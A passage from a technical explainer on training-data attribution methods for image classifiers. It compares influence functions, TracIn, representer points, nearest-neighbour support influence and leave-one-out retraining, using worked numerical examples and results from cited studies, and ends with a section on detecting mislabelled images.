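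The fourth image is a redbone, yet it helps. Its errors are (0.05, 0.65, −0.70), so the bracket is −0.03 + 0.325 − 0.07 = 0.225. The only positive term comes from "walker hound", to which the model assigns too much probability in both photographs. A training step on the redbone lowers the walker hound score for images with similar features, including the beagle. If the step changes the beagle's three scores by −0.005, −0.065 and 0.070, its probability of "beagle" rises from 0.400 to 0.409.

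The last row shows that breed alone doesn't determine whether a support image helps or harms. The network scores that redbone too highly as a beagle, so a training step on it lowers the beagle score. In an NW vote, both redbones would be harmful, and they would have the same support influence if they were equally far from the query, because the vote doesn't depend on how the classifier would label the support image.

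The network already classifies the beagle in the second row with almost no error, so training on it changes little, however similar it is to the query. In a vote, a beagle that close to the query would rank near the top. Unlike support influence, which favours images close to the query, influence through the parameters favours images on which the network makes larger errors.

Two images with the same label never give a negative first bracket. Images with different labels give a positive one only if the probabilities overlap enough, which means that

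$$p\cdot p_s > p_s(\text{query's label}) + p(\text{training image's label})$$

For the helpful redbone, the overlap is 0.375 and the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. With only two classes, the condition always fails because there is no third class for both images to be confused with.

So shared confusion can't explain Koh and Liang's helpful dogs. The inverse Hessian can. Suppose the final layer has two features, with values of 1.0 and 0.2 for the fish and 0.2 and 1.0 for a training dog. Suppose also that the Hessian and its inverse are

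$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The plain similarity $h\cdot h_s$ is 0.4, but $h^{\top}H^{-1}h_s$ is −0.08. The change of sign means that the dog image helps the prediction instead of harming it. Giving the dog more weight in training makes the second feature weaker evidence for "fish", by 0.6 units. Many training fish have both features, so the first feature has to become stronger evidence, by 0.2 units, for the layer to keep fitting them. The query has a lot of the first feature and little of the second, so its score for "fish" gains 0.2 from the first and loses 0.12 from the second, a net gain of 0.08.

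Koh and Liang saw the same mechanism in their model for handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image with the query's label was classed as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, the label no longer determined whether an image was helpful or harmful.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports a ten-class case in which the most helpful images for a handwritten 0 were other 0s and occasionally 6s, and the harmful ones included malformed 0s. The paper attributes the 6s' helpfulness to their visual similarity to the query. Similarity alone would not make them helpful, because a 6 that the network nearly classifies as a 0 should lower the score for 0, like the redbone in the last row of the table. Either the network was confusing both the 6s and the query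 with a third digit, or the inverse Hessian reversed the sign.

### Adding up the steps of training

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealised run in which each step uses one training image. A fall in the query's loss during a step counts in favour of the image used in that step, and a rise counts against it. An image's score is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used it, with falls counted as positive and rises as negative. The scores of all the training images add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run.

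For a small step, the fall in the loss is approximately the step size $\eta$ multiplied by the gradient product from the beagle example. Replaying every step for every query would take too long, so the practical version adds up the products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn} \approx \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L_k(q)\cdot\nabla L_k(z)$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the idealised run is unrealistic because training on one image at a time would be far too slow. Real training uses batches, and the method divides each step among the images in the batch according to their gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of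 training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because by the end the loss has flattened out and the gradients carry little information.

TracIn divides the result of the actual training run among the training images, while Koh and Liang's function estimates the result of a different run. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one may change nothing, but TracIn credits both copies for the steps in which they took part. Their results can also differ for the helpful dog, which helps through the way other images' steps would change in its presence. TracIn credits those steps to the other images. When applied only to the final layer of a two-class network with no negative feature values, TracIn scores every dog as harmful to every fish, as in a vote.

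Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on finding wrong labels, but they also printed examples from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. For a correctly classified cat, TracIn, Koh and Liang's influence function and a third method, representer points, all returned mostly cats as proponents (helpful images) and mostly dogs as opponents (harmful ones). Garima and colleagues judged TracIn to be more consistent about the type of cat and dog. For a misclassified automobile, TracIn's proponents were automobiles of a similar kind. An NW head could have produced much the same lists, so these examples don't show what tracing influence through the parameters adds.

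The ImageNet examples, from a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, are more varied. A church had castles as opponents, and a Boston bull had French bulldogs. A chameleon's opponents included another lizard, an agama, but also broccoli and jackfruit, which suggests that the network relied partly on green, bumpy texture. When the network classified a microphone as a band-aid, the top proponents were microphones of a different style, and Garima and colleagues suggest adding training images that look more like the query.

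They observe that the proponents mostly shared the query's label, but they had first removed every training image that the network misclassified. Such images have large gradients and are strong proponents or opponents for many queries. This filter would also remove the helpful redbone, which the network classifies as "walker hound". Training images from other classes help most when the network misclassifies them, so the printed examples probably understate how common such help is.

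### Should the most helpful image share the query's class?

Hanawa and colleagues turned the expectation of matching labels into a test. They rank the training images for each query and check whether the image at the top belongs to the class that the network predicts. They ran the test on 500 queries at a time, repeated it ten times for each model, and used the predicted label wherever a formula needs the query's label. These are some of their pass rates:

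| Ranking | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, logistic regression | Handwritten digits, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Influence function, size removed | 12% | 13% | 82% |
| Gradient product | 71% | 100% | 30% |
| Gradient product, size removed | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Distance between final features | 75% | – | 99% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a random choice would pass about 10 per cent of the time. The influence function did no better than that in any of the three columns. Hanawa and colleagues attribute this to a few training images with very large gradients, which rank highest for query after query, regardless of class. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients removes the effect of size, so that only their directions count.

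That explanation fits the digits, where removing size raises the pass rate from 9 to 82 per cent, but not CIFAR-10, where the rate stays close to chance. In the logistic regression column, the plain gradient product passes every time, and the influence function differs from it only by the inverse Hessian. Either the inverse Hessian brings out a great deal of real influence across classes in this model, or the program computed it badly, and we can't tell which from this test.

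Hanawa and colleagues defend their requirement on the grounds that a user might reject a correct prediction because its explanation seems odd. An explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks broken, and research on algorithm aversion has found that people stop relying on an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. The requirement is reasonable for a display that presents its images as similar to the query, but Hanawa and colleagues did not test it on people. A display that always looks sensible may also lead users to accept wrong predictions. In the bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who saw only images of the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions.

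The requirement is an unfair test of influence, because if the redbone does the most to lower the beagle's loss, a correct method must rank it first and therefore fail. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is correct. Support influence computed with the predicted label would always pass, even with an untrained feature extractor, because the formula gives positive scores only to images of that class. Computed with the true label, it would fail for every misclassified query, even though its list of helpful images would be correct.

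Hanawa and colleagues also ran a harder test, which a method can't pass just by matching labels. They merged a dataset's classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether each method's top-ranked training image came from the query's original class. Averaged over all their models, the gradient product with size removed passed 75 per cent of the time, distance between final features 63 per cent, and the influence function 31 per cent. Passing this test is better evidence that a ranking reflects what the network has learned about individual images, though the test still measures resemblance rather than influence.

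A low pass rate is a practical warning that the list of influential images may not be specific to the query. If the same few images top the list for every query, the list may be right about what shaped the model, but it is little help in understanding any particular query. A user can check for this quickly by comparing the lists for several unrelated queries.

### Explaining a class score without the true label

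Koh and Liang's function and TracIn both use the gradient of the query's loss, which depends on the true label through $e_y$, so both need that label, as support influence does. Garima and colleagues note that both methods can instead explain a class score, the number that the final layer produces for a class before softmax. The gradient of a score doesn't depend on the true label, so a user can ask which training images raised the score for "walker hound" without knowing the dog's breed.

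Representer points, the third method in the cat comparison, explain only scores. Sui, Wu and Sanner, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, describe how the method writes the score for a class $c$ as a sum over the training images:

$$\text{score}_c(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,c}\,(h_i\cdot h)$$

$\alpha_{i,c}$ is proportional to the training image's error for class $c$, with the sign reversed. The formula resembles an NW vote, since each training image contributes according to its similarity to the query. But the sum is exact only if the final layer is retrained with a penalty on large parameters, which produces a slightly different model. Sui and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength changed the top images for the same query. They also found the same three training images at the top for four different queries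 with the same predicted class, because the size of $\alpha$ outweighed the similarity. Their revised method uses the Hessian and explains the original network, and its top images differ from query to query.

The same training image can count as opposing when influence is measured on a class's score and as helpful when it is measured on the loss. An image's error is negative only for its own class. If features can't be negative, a training step on the image raises the score for that class and lowers all the others, so only beagles can raise the beagle score, as in a vote. The helpful redbone changes the query's scores in the proportions −0.05 for beagle, −0.65 for walker hound and 0.70 for redbone. It lowers the beagle score slightly but makes "beagle" more probable because the walker hound score falls much further. A list of only the images that raise the beagle score would leave it out.

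A user can avoid this by storing all three changes for each training image. These changes show that the redbone counts against "walker hound" even before anyone has identified the breed. Once someone identifies the dog as a beagle, the user can multiply each change by the query's corresponding error (−0.60, 0.50, 0.10) and add the results. The sum is −0.225, which means the redbone lowers the loss and is therefore helpful.

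## Removing images and training again

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct way to check an influence score against training. Researchers have often used it to test parametric influence functions, which are meant to predict the result of retraining. Support influence covers only part of that result.

### The two roles of a training image

Retraining an NW classifier without a photograph removes its vote and also changes the extractor. Support influence measures only the first effect.

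Wang and Sabuncu trained their bird networks for 40,000 steps, each using four training photographs as queries and ten random support images per query. Each of the 5,794 training photographs therefore served as a query about 28 times and as a support image about 276 times. If every support set held one image of the query's species, a given photograph was a support image for another given photograph of the same species about once during training. For two photographs of different species, the chance was about 1 in 23. The extractor therefore had little opportunity to learn about particular pairs. It learned features that worked across many votes among ten support images, and the explanations use those features in a single vote among all 5,794 photographs.

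A photograph can matter much more in the small votes than in the full vote. In a set of ten, it may be the only image of its species, so the species' whole probability depends on it. In the full vote, the species has about 28 other images, and if several of them are closer to the query, the photograph's weight is negligible. Its support influence may then be near zero even if the extractor learned a good deal from it.

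The two roles can also have opposite effects. Suppose a support image has weight $w$ in a training vote that gives the true label a probability of $f$. With a temperature of 1, the loss falls at a rate of $w(1-f)/f$ as the image gets closer to the query if their labels match, and at a rate of $w$ as it gets farther away if they differ. Apart from the sign, these rates are the small-weight approximations to support influence. So the images that do the most harm in training votes also give the extractor its strongest training signal for separating the classes. A sunflower that resembles a barbeton daisy harms the vote, but it may have helped the network learn to tell the two flowers apart.

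In the five-dog example, removing the walker hound C from the vote raises the probability of "beagle" from 0.40 to 0.615. Suppose an extractor trained without C is worse at telling the two breeds apart, so D, the other walker hound, moves from a distance of 2.85 to 1.80, and the beagle A moves from 2.15 to 2.40. The probability of "beagle" is then 0.388, and the loss is 0.946, up from the original 0.916. C's support influence is −0.431, but the changed extractor adds 0.461 to the loss. C's leave-one-out score is therefore 0.030, which makes C count as helpful. These distances are invented, and removing one photograph among thousands would rarely move the features so far. But that photograph's weight in the vote would usually be tiny too, so even a small change in the features could reverse the sign of its score.

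*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes a similar criticism of influence functions, that scores that come only from the final model miss how an example shaped the updates during training. Support influence also uses only the final extractor.

Wang and Sabuncu report no experiment that retrains an NW classifier without its harmful images, so their paper doesn't show how often removing images from training has the same effect as removing them from the vote. A test could separate the two effects by training one set of extractors with the harmful images and another without them, then running each extractor's vote both with and without those images. It would also need to remove random images of the same classes for comparison and repeat the training several times, because new starting values alone would change the neighbours.

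### How stable is leave-one-out?

The evidence from retraining is mixed for parametric influence functions. Their estimates match retraining well for logistic regression, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) often found poor agreement in deep networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method for handling the inverse Hessian, and the query. Wang and Sabuncu cite Basu and colleagues when they introduce support influence as an alternative, but they don't report how well support influence predicts retraining, which is the test Basu and colleagues applied to influence functions.

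A poor match could also mean that the standard is unreliable. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, checked whether leave-one-out gives the same answer twice. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For each test image, they computed the influence of every training image in two networks that differed only in their starting values, and measured the correlation between the two lists of scores. They did this for all six pairs of four networks, then repeated the experiment with different orders of the training data and different batch sizes. These are the average Pearson correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale:

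| Score | Different starting values | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Representer points | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gradient product, size removed | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Between networks trained from different starting values, the tenth of images with the highest leave-one-out scores overlapped by 19 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for unrelated lists. On a second task, telling handwritten As from Bs, the leave-one-out correlations were below 0.02 in all three comparisons.

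K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out is a poor standard for deep networks, and they recommend averaging influence scores over several trained networks. However, their tasks are an extreme case, because the networks were right at least 95 per cent of the time. Removing one digit out of 1,000 probably changed the loss very little, and chance could easily hide the effect. Harder tasks might give more stable scores.

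The stable methods in the table aren't necessarily more accurate. For example, ranking the training images by file name would give a perfect correlation every time. K and Søgaard planted examples to corrupt the model, and the most stable methods, representer points and the two gradient products, were the worst at detecting them.

Someone could run the same check on support influence by training several NW networks and comparing their scores. The comparison should treat images with the true label separately from the rest, because an image's label alone determines whether its score is positive or negative. Two networks with quite different neighbours would therefore still score the same images as helpful.

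### A different counterfactual

Bae and colleagues accept that influence functions often fail to predict retraining, but argue that they accurately answer another question. They trace the mismatch to five sources:

- **Starting point.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from the original, untrained parameters, while an influence function asks how an already trained network would shift. In a deep network, the two starting points can lead to different solutions.
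- **Damping.** The constant that makes the Hessian invertible also penalises any movement away from the current parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If engineers resume a run that they had stopped early, this time without one image, much of the change comes from the extra training, not from the missing image.
- **Linear approximation.** The formula extrapolates from a very small change in the image's weight to its complete removal.
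- **Inexact solution.** The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three change the question, and only the last two are errors in answering it. Bae and colleagues define the altered question as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the network's current parameters and $z$ the image to remove. The PBRF looks for the parameters that minimise

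$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training images. With cross-entropy, this means training the network on its own current predictions instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which cancels that image's contribution to training. The third keeps the parameters close to their current values, with $\lambda$ as the damping constant. Together, the terms describe how the current network would change if it forgot one image and everything else changed as little as possible.

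To test this, Bae and colleagues trained several kinds of network on a tenth of the handwritten digits. They deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and compared the influence function's prediction for the test loss with three actual results. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
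| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is convincing, although the order of the images matches less closely than the values do. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. With 20 deletions, the first two columns are too noisy to show much beyond the lack of a consistent relationship. For example, a few extreme values probably produced the −0.55, since the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01.

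Bae and colleagues also measured how much each of the five sources of mismatch changed the networks' outputs, on tasks that ranged from tables of numbers to a small language model. The three changes to the question had larger effects than the two errors, though all five effects were small in logistic regression. More weight decay reduced the mismatch, as Basu and colleagues had found, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong effect of network depth. The error of the linear approximation grew sharply when they removed a larger share of the training data, so an influence function is less reliable for a large batch than for a single image.

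Researchers still disagree about which standard to use. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard, while *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The choice depends on what the user plans to do. The PBRF may be good enough for finding training images worth inspecting. But an engineer who plans to delete a batch and train a new network needs to know how the new network will behave, and the PBRF describes an adjustment to the old one. Like the PBRF, support influence gets an accurate answer by holding most of the trained network in place.

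### A distribution of trained networks

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain the poor match differently in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Because training involves chance, a dataset determines a distribution of possible networks, and each training run draws one. An image's influence is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one image from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so comparing two single runs mostly measures chance.

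Measuring the effect of removing a single image can take hundreds of training runs. Suppose a query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing an image raises its average by 0.01. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.005, an engineer would need 800 runs with the image and 800 without it. If removing a group of images raised the average by 0.1, eight runs with the group and eight without it would give the same relative precision.

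Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, even if it changes their average only modestly. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average less but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also used influence functions to find images of handwritten digits whose removal should make a measurement more consistent between runs, and retraining without those images confirmed that it did. An engineer who wants repeatable results could use influence functions in this way, even for images that seem to matter little to the average prediction.

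Their main theorem connects influence functions to actual training runs. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which traces a run step by step to calculate how the final parameters would have changed if one image had counted slightly less throughout. Unlike TracIn, this method includes the change's effect on later steps that use other images. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, as training continues, the result converges to the influence formula at whichever minimum the run has reached, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat.

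The theorem doesn't require the loss to be bowl-shaped overall, so it covers many more networks than the original derivation. But training must converge to a local minimum, with step sizes that shrink in a particular way, and the loss must meet some technical conditions around the minima. In a test on a small dataset of concrete samples, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions, which the influence formula ignores, contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes.

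This gives a user some reason to compute influence scores on several trained networks and treat their average as a prediction of retraining's effect. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Bae and colleagues. If noise causes the mismatch, the estimates should approach the average effect of retraining as the number of runs grows. If influence functions measure something else, a gap should remain however many runs the user averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. But removing one image changes so little that predicting no change would also come close, so removing groups of images is a harder test.

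### Nearest neighbours on the retraining test

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on a method much like the helpful half of a support influence list. For each query, they ranked the training images of the same class by how close their features were to the query's. Support influence also ranks images within that class by closeness, so the two orders would be identical if both methods used the same features and distance measure.

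Singla and colleagues took the features from a network trained without labels, using a self-supervised method called MoCo. This method trains the network to recognise two altered versions of the same photograph. They then replaced Euclidean distance with a measure tailored to each query. They trained a linear classifier to separate the query from all training images of its class, and ranked those images by their distance from the classifier's boundary. This puts more emphasis on the features that make the query unusual for its class.

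Their measure, data removal support, is the smallest number of training images whose removal makes the retrained network misclassify the query. A better ranking should yield a smaller set. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, they searched for the smallest set by removing the top 1,280 images in a ranking, then repeatedly adjusting the number up or down. At each size they trained five networks and averaged the results, for a total of 35 networks per photograph for each ranking.

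They compared their neighbours with two more expensive methods. Datamodels trains thousands of networks on random halves of the training set and fits a linear formula that predicts the result for a query from the images that were present. TRAK uses compressed gradients from a smaller number of networks. This table gives the share of photographs that each method could flip, along with a second measure:

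| Method | Networks used for the ranking | Flipped by removing fewer than 500 images | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 23% | 55% | 0.08 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% | 0.24 |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% | 0.15 |

On the removal test, neighbours found with one network trained without labels did at least as well as Datamodels with 10,000 networks trained with labels. With 50,000 networks, Datamodels did better than the neighbours. It found the smaller set for about 40 of the 100 photographs, the neighbours found it for 16, and the rest were tied. On MobileNetV2, a different kind of network, the neighbours beat Datamodels with 50,000 networks.

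The removed sets are large, however. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 1,280 is about a quarter of the class, and a network trained without them may predict that class less often. Removing 1,280 random images of the class would show how much the choice of neighbours matters. On ImageNet the sets were smaller, and the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs flipped after the removal of fewer than 130 images. But Singla and colleagues trained only one network at each step, and these networks were right only 67 per cent of the time, so some of the flips may be due to chance.

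The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a different ability. The researchers train networks on many random subsets of the training set and record the query's margin for each, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attribution method predicts the order of these margins by adding up its scores for the images in each subset:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\Bigl(\text{margin after training on } S_j,\ \sum_{i\in S_j}\text{score}_i\Bigr)$$

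Suppose three images have scores of 3, 1 and −2. The remaining scores add up to 4 if we leave out the third image, 1 if we leave out the second, and −1 if we leave out the first. If the retrained margins for these subsets are 2.1, 1.5 and 0.3, they are in the same order as the totals, so the LDS is 1.

This measure requires negative scores as well as positive ones, so Singla and colleagues gave each image a score that grows with its closeness to the query, positive if its label matched and negative otherwise. They set all but the top 5 per cent of scores to zero. The resulting method is roughly similar to support influence. Its LDS was only 0.08, the same as TRAK's with five networks. TRAK with 100 networks reached 0.22, and Datamodels with 300,000 reached 0.56.

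The two results are compatible. To flip a prediction, a method only has to find a group of images that strongly affects that prediction. To get a high LDS, the method has to predict the effect of training on random subsets. Each subset leaves out some of those images along with thousands of others, so the method has to add up all their effects, including small and negative ones. Singla and colleagues consider the removal test more relevant to debugging, which is reasonable if the user wants to know which images a prediction depends on. But the removal test covers only the helpful images, so the low LDS is the only evidence here about scores that label nearby images of other classes harmful.

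Results from diffusion models, which generate images, also suggest caution in calling training images harmful. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that influence functions predicted too often that removing a group of images would lower the loss, when in practice removal mostly raised it. Support influence counts every image of another class as harmful, which with 200 bird species is about 99.5 per cent of the training set. For most of those images, removing just that one and training again would probably not improve the prediction.

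The choice of features also affects how far Singla and colleagues' result carries over to an NW head. Features from ordinary supervised training did worse than MoCo's on the removal test, possibly because supervised training draws all images of a class together and so loses some of the differences that make particular images matter for a query. An NW head draws them together more explicitly, so its neighbours might do worse still. But its predictions come directly from those neighbours, which might make them do better. Running the removal test on an NW classifier with its own features would show which effect is stronger.

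Singla and colleagues' comparison covers methods from 2022 and 2023, so it can't rank nearest neighbours against the methods of 2025 and 2026. More recent work on text-to-image models still searches for neighbours, but with different features. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) found that standard features did well above chance, but warned that visually similar images aren't necessarily influential, and trained the features further for attribution. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) train a feature space to reproduce the results of a slower attribution method, so that a quick search returns influential images. The slower method approximates a retraining test like Singla and colleagues'. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* defines images as influential if a model retrained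 without them could no longer produce the same picture. These models generate images rather than classify them, so their results don't compare directly with the figures for CIFAR-10. They do suggest that training features to predict the effects of removal could improve neighbour-based scores for classifiers.

### What a user can claim

Suppose a sunflower photograph has a support influence of −0.02 on the misclassified daisy. Deleting the photograph from the support set while keeping the extractor would lower this network's loss on this query by 0.02, and the user doesn't need to test this further. The score doesn't show that the photograph damaged the network, or that a network trained without it would do better.

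For a single network, a parametric influence score of −0.02 is most safely read as a prediction that making the network forget the photograph, with as little other change as possible, would lower the loss by about 0.02. To claim that retraining would do the same on average, the user should compute the score on several networks and check a few cases by retraining, preferably with groups of images large enough for their effect to exceed the random variation between training runs.

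If the features have passed a removal test on similar data, the user can conclude from a list of close neighbours with the query's label that the prediction probably depends on images like these as a group, and that training without enough of them could reverse it. A single image's position in the list is little help in predicting what would happen if only that image were missing.

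## Wrong labels: testing what harmful images reveal

A list of harmful images is usually hard to check because nobody knows beforehand which images belong on it. Wrong labels are an exception, because a researcher can change some labels on purpose, train a classifier on the altered data, and count how many of the altered images appear near the top of the list.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose a photograph of a beagle is labeled "walker hound". If the feature extractor places the photograph by its appearance, its features will be close to those of other beagles. The photograph then gets a high weight whenever the query is a beagle, and all of that weight goes to the wrong class. Walker hound queries are farther away, so the photograph rarely helps them, even though its label matches theirs.

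A single score can't reveal this. In an NW vote, even a perfectly labelled photograph is harmful to every query of another class. The mislabelled beagle differs from a real walker hound because it harms one class a great deal and gives its own class almost nothing in return. To see both effects, a user can add up the image's support influence over a labelled validation set:

$$S_i = \sum_{\text{queries with its label}} \ln\frac{f_q - f_q w_{iq}}{f_q - w_{iq}} \;+ \sum_{\text{other queries}} \ln(1-w_{iq})$$

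Here $f_q$ is the probability of query $q$'s true label, and $w_{iq}$ is the weight of support image $i$ in that query's vote. The sum is the total amount the validation loss would rise if image $i$ were removed from the support set.

The next table compares four photographs labelled "walker hound" on a validation set of ten beagles and ten walker hounds. The weights are invented, and the true label has a probability of 0.60 in every vote.

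| Photograph | Weight, beagle queries | Weight, walker hound queries | Sum over beagles | Sum over walker hounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical walker hound | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mislabelled beagle | 0.10 | 0.01 | −1.05 | 0.07 | −0.99 |
| Walker hound that looks like a beagle | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.62 | 0.36 | −0.26 |
| Walker hound with unusual colouring | 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.51 | 0.03 | −0.48 |

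The mislabelled photograph has the lowest total, but two correctly labelled ones are also below zero. When the weights are small, the helpful and harmful scores for each query nearly cancel, so the totals of all the support images add up to roughly zero. Some images will therefore be harmful on balance even if every label is correct. The totals are best used to decide which images to inspect first, and zero is not a meaningful cut-off.

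The calculation also assumes that the wrong label hasn't changed where the extractor places the photograph. But the extractor trains on that label too, and each time the photograph serves as a training query, the loss pulls its features towards those of the walker hounds. A network that memorises the label may place the beagle among them, where its total would look normal. A user can avoid this by taking the features from a network that wasn't trained on the photograph's label, such as one trained on the other half of the data.

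### Self-influence and training loss

Adding up scores requires a validation set with reliable labels. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) contrasts this approach with self-influence, which needs no validation set. Self-influence is the effect of a training image on the loss for that same image. With the parametric influence function, it is

$$I_{\text{self}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

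If an image resembles many others with the same label, the model can predict its label without training on it, and the score is low. Mucsányi and colleagues describe mislabelled images as typical "one of its kind" data. No similar image has the same wrong label, so the model learns that label only from the image itself.

Self-influence can also be measured in the NW vote by using a support image as its own query. Its distance to itself is zero, so it gets a large weight, say 0.5. If other images with its label hold 0.45 of the remaining 0.5, removing the image from the support set raises its loss by only 0.054. If they hold 0.05, the loss rises by 1.705. Self-influence in the vote therefore measures how much the labels of an image's neighbours differ from its own.

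Koh and Liang tested self-influence on emails rather than images. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression to recognise spam from word counts. They simulated a person who checks a limited number of emails and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, each with different flips, checking emails in order of self-influence found more errors than checking in order of training loss or at random, and test accuracy recovered after fewer checks.

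Training loss is the right baseline because it requires no Hessian or gradients and is often high for mislabelled examples. In the one-parameter model with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, self-influence is half the training loss for every value, so the two rankings are identical. They differ when the examples have different features. In two-class logistic regression, self-influence is the squared error multiplied by $h^{\top}H^{-1}h/n$, a factor that is larger for unusual features. With the two-feature Hessian from the dog-and-fish example, an email with features (1.41, 0) has twice the self-influence of one with features (1, 1) if the model makes the same error on both. Most training examples there have both features, so the first email moves the model's prediction further towards its own label, and its loss understates how badly a model trained without it would predict that label.

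*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes a similar test on images. Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10 per cent of the training labels at random, retrained, and counted the changed labels among the 10 to 50 per cent of images with the highest self-influence. They plot the results but don't give exact rates in the text. They also ranked handwritten digits with their original labels, and judged 16 of the top 20 mislabelled or ambiguous. Two images labelled 3 looked more like malformed 8s, and two labelled 7 looked like a 4 or a 9.

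This is encouraging because these problems arose naturally. But the count combines wrong labels with digits that are merely hard to read, and Zhu and Cangelosi knew the images were top-ranked when they judged them. They mention training loss as a simpler heuristic and argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis, but they don't compare the two numerically. A person could compare the two rankings with little effort by judging the top 20 images from each, mixed with 20 random ones, without knowing which were which.

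Later studies compare influence methods with one another. *f-INE* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate influence despite the randomness of training, tests its method on handwritten digits with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. The method found the errors about as well as TracIn (a difference of 0.05 per cent), and on average did better than ordinary influence functions by 3.83 per cent and TRAK by 13.85 per cent. The leading methods differ so little here that the digits may no longer be hard enough to separate them.

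Self-influence can fail on harder images if the network memorises the wrong labels. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a test with a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on part of CIFAR-10. Influence functions missed many wrong labels because mislabelled images could have smaller gradients than clean ones. The network had probably already fitted the wrong labels, which leaves little loss and therefore small gradients. Ranking by training loss at the end of such a run would fail for the same reason.

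The proposed remedy is to compare an image's loss under the original model and under one updated on that image. The loss changes little for a clean image, because the training set contains similar images with similar labels, and tends to change more for a mislabelled one. A simpler precaution would be to record the loss early in training, before the network memorises the wrong labels.

How the researcher plants the errors also matters. A random change usually produces an absurd label, such as "teapot" for a beagle. Garima and colleagues instead relabelled 10 per cent of their training images with the incorrect class that the model scored highest, so a beagle would become a walker hound. These errors are closer to the mistakes people make. They are probably also harder to detect, because a model that already gives "walker hound" a high probability has a lower loss on that label than on "teapot".

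### Errors in one class

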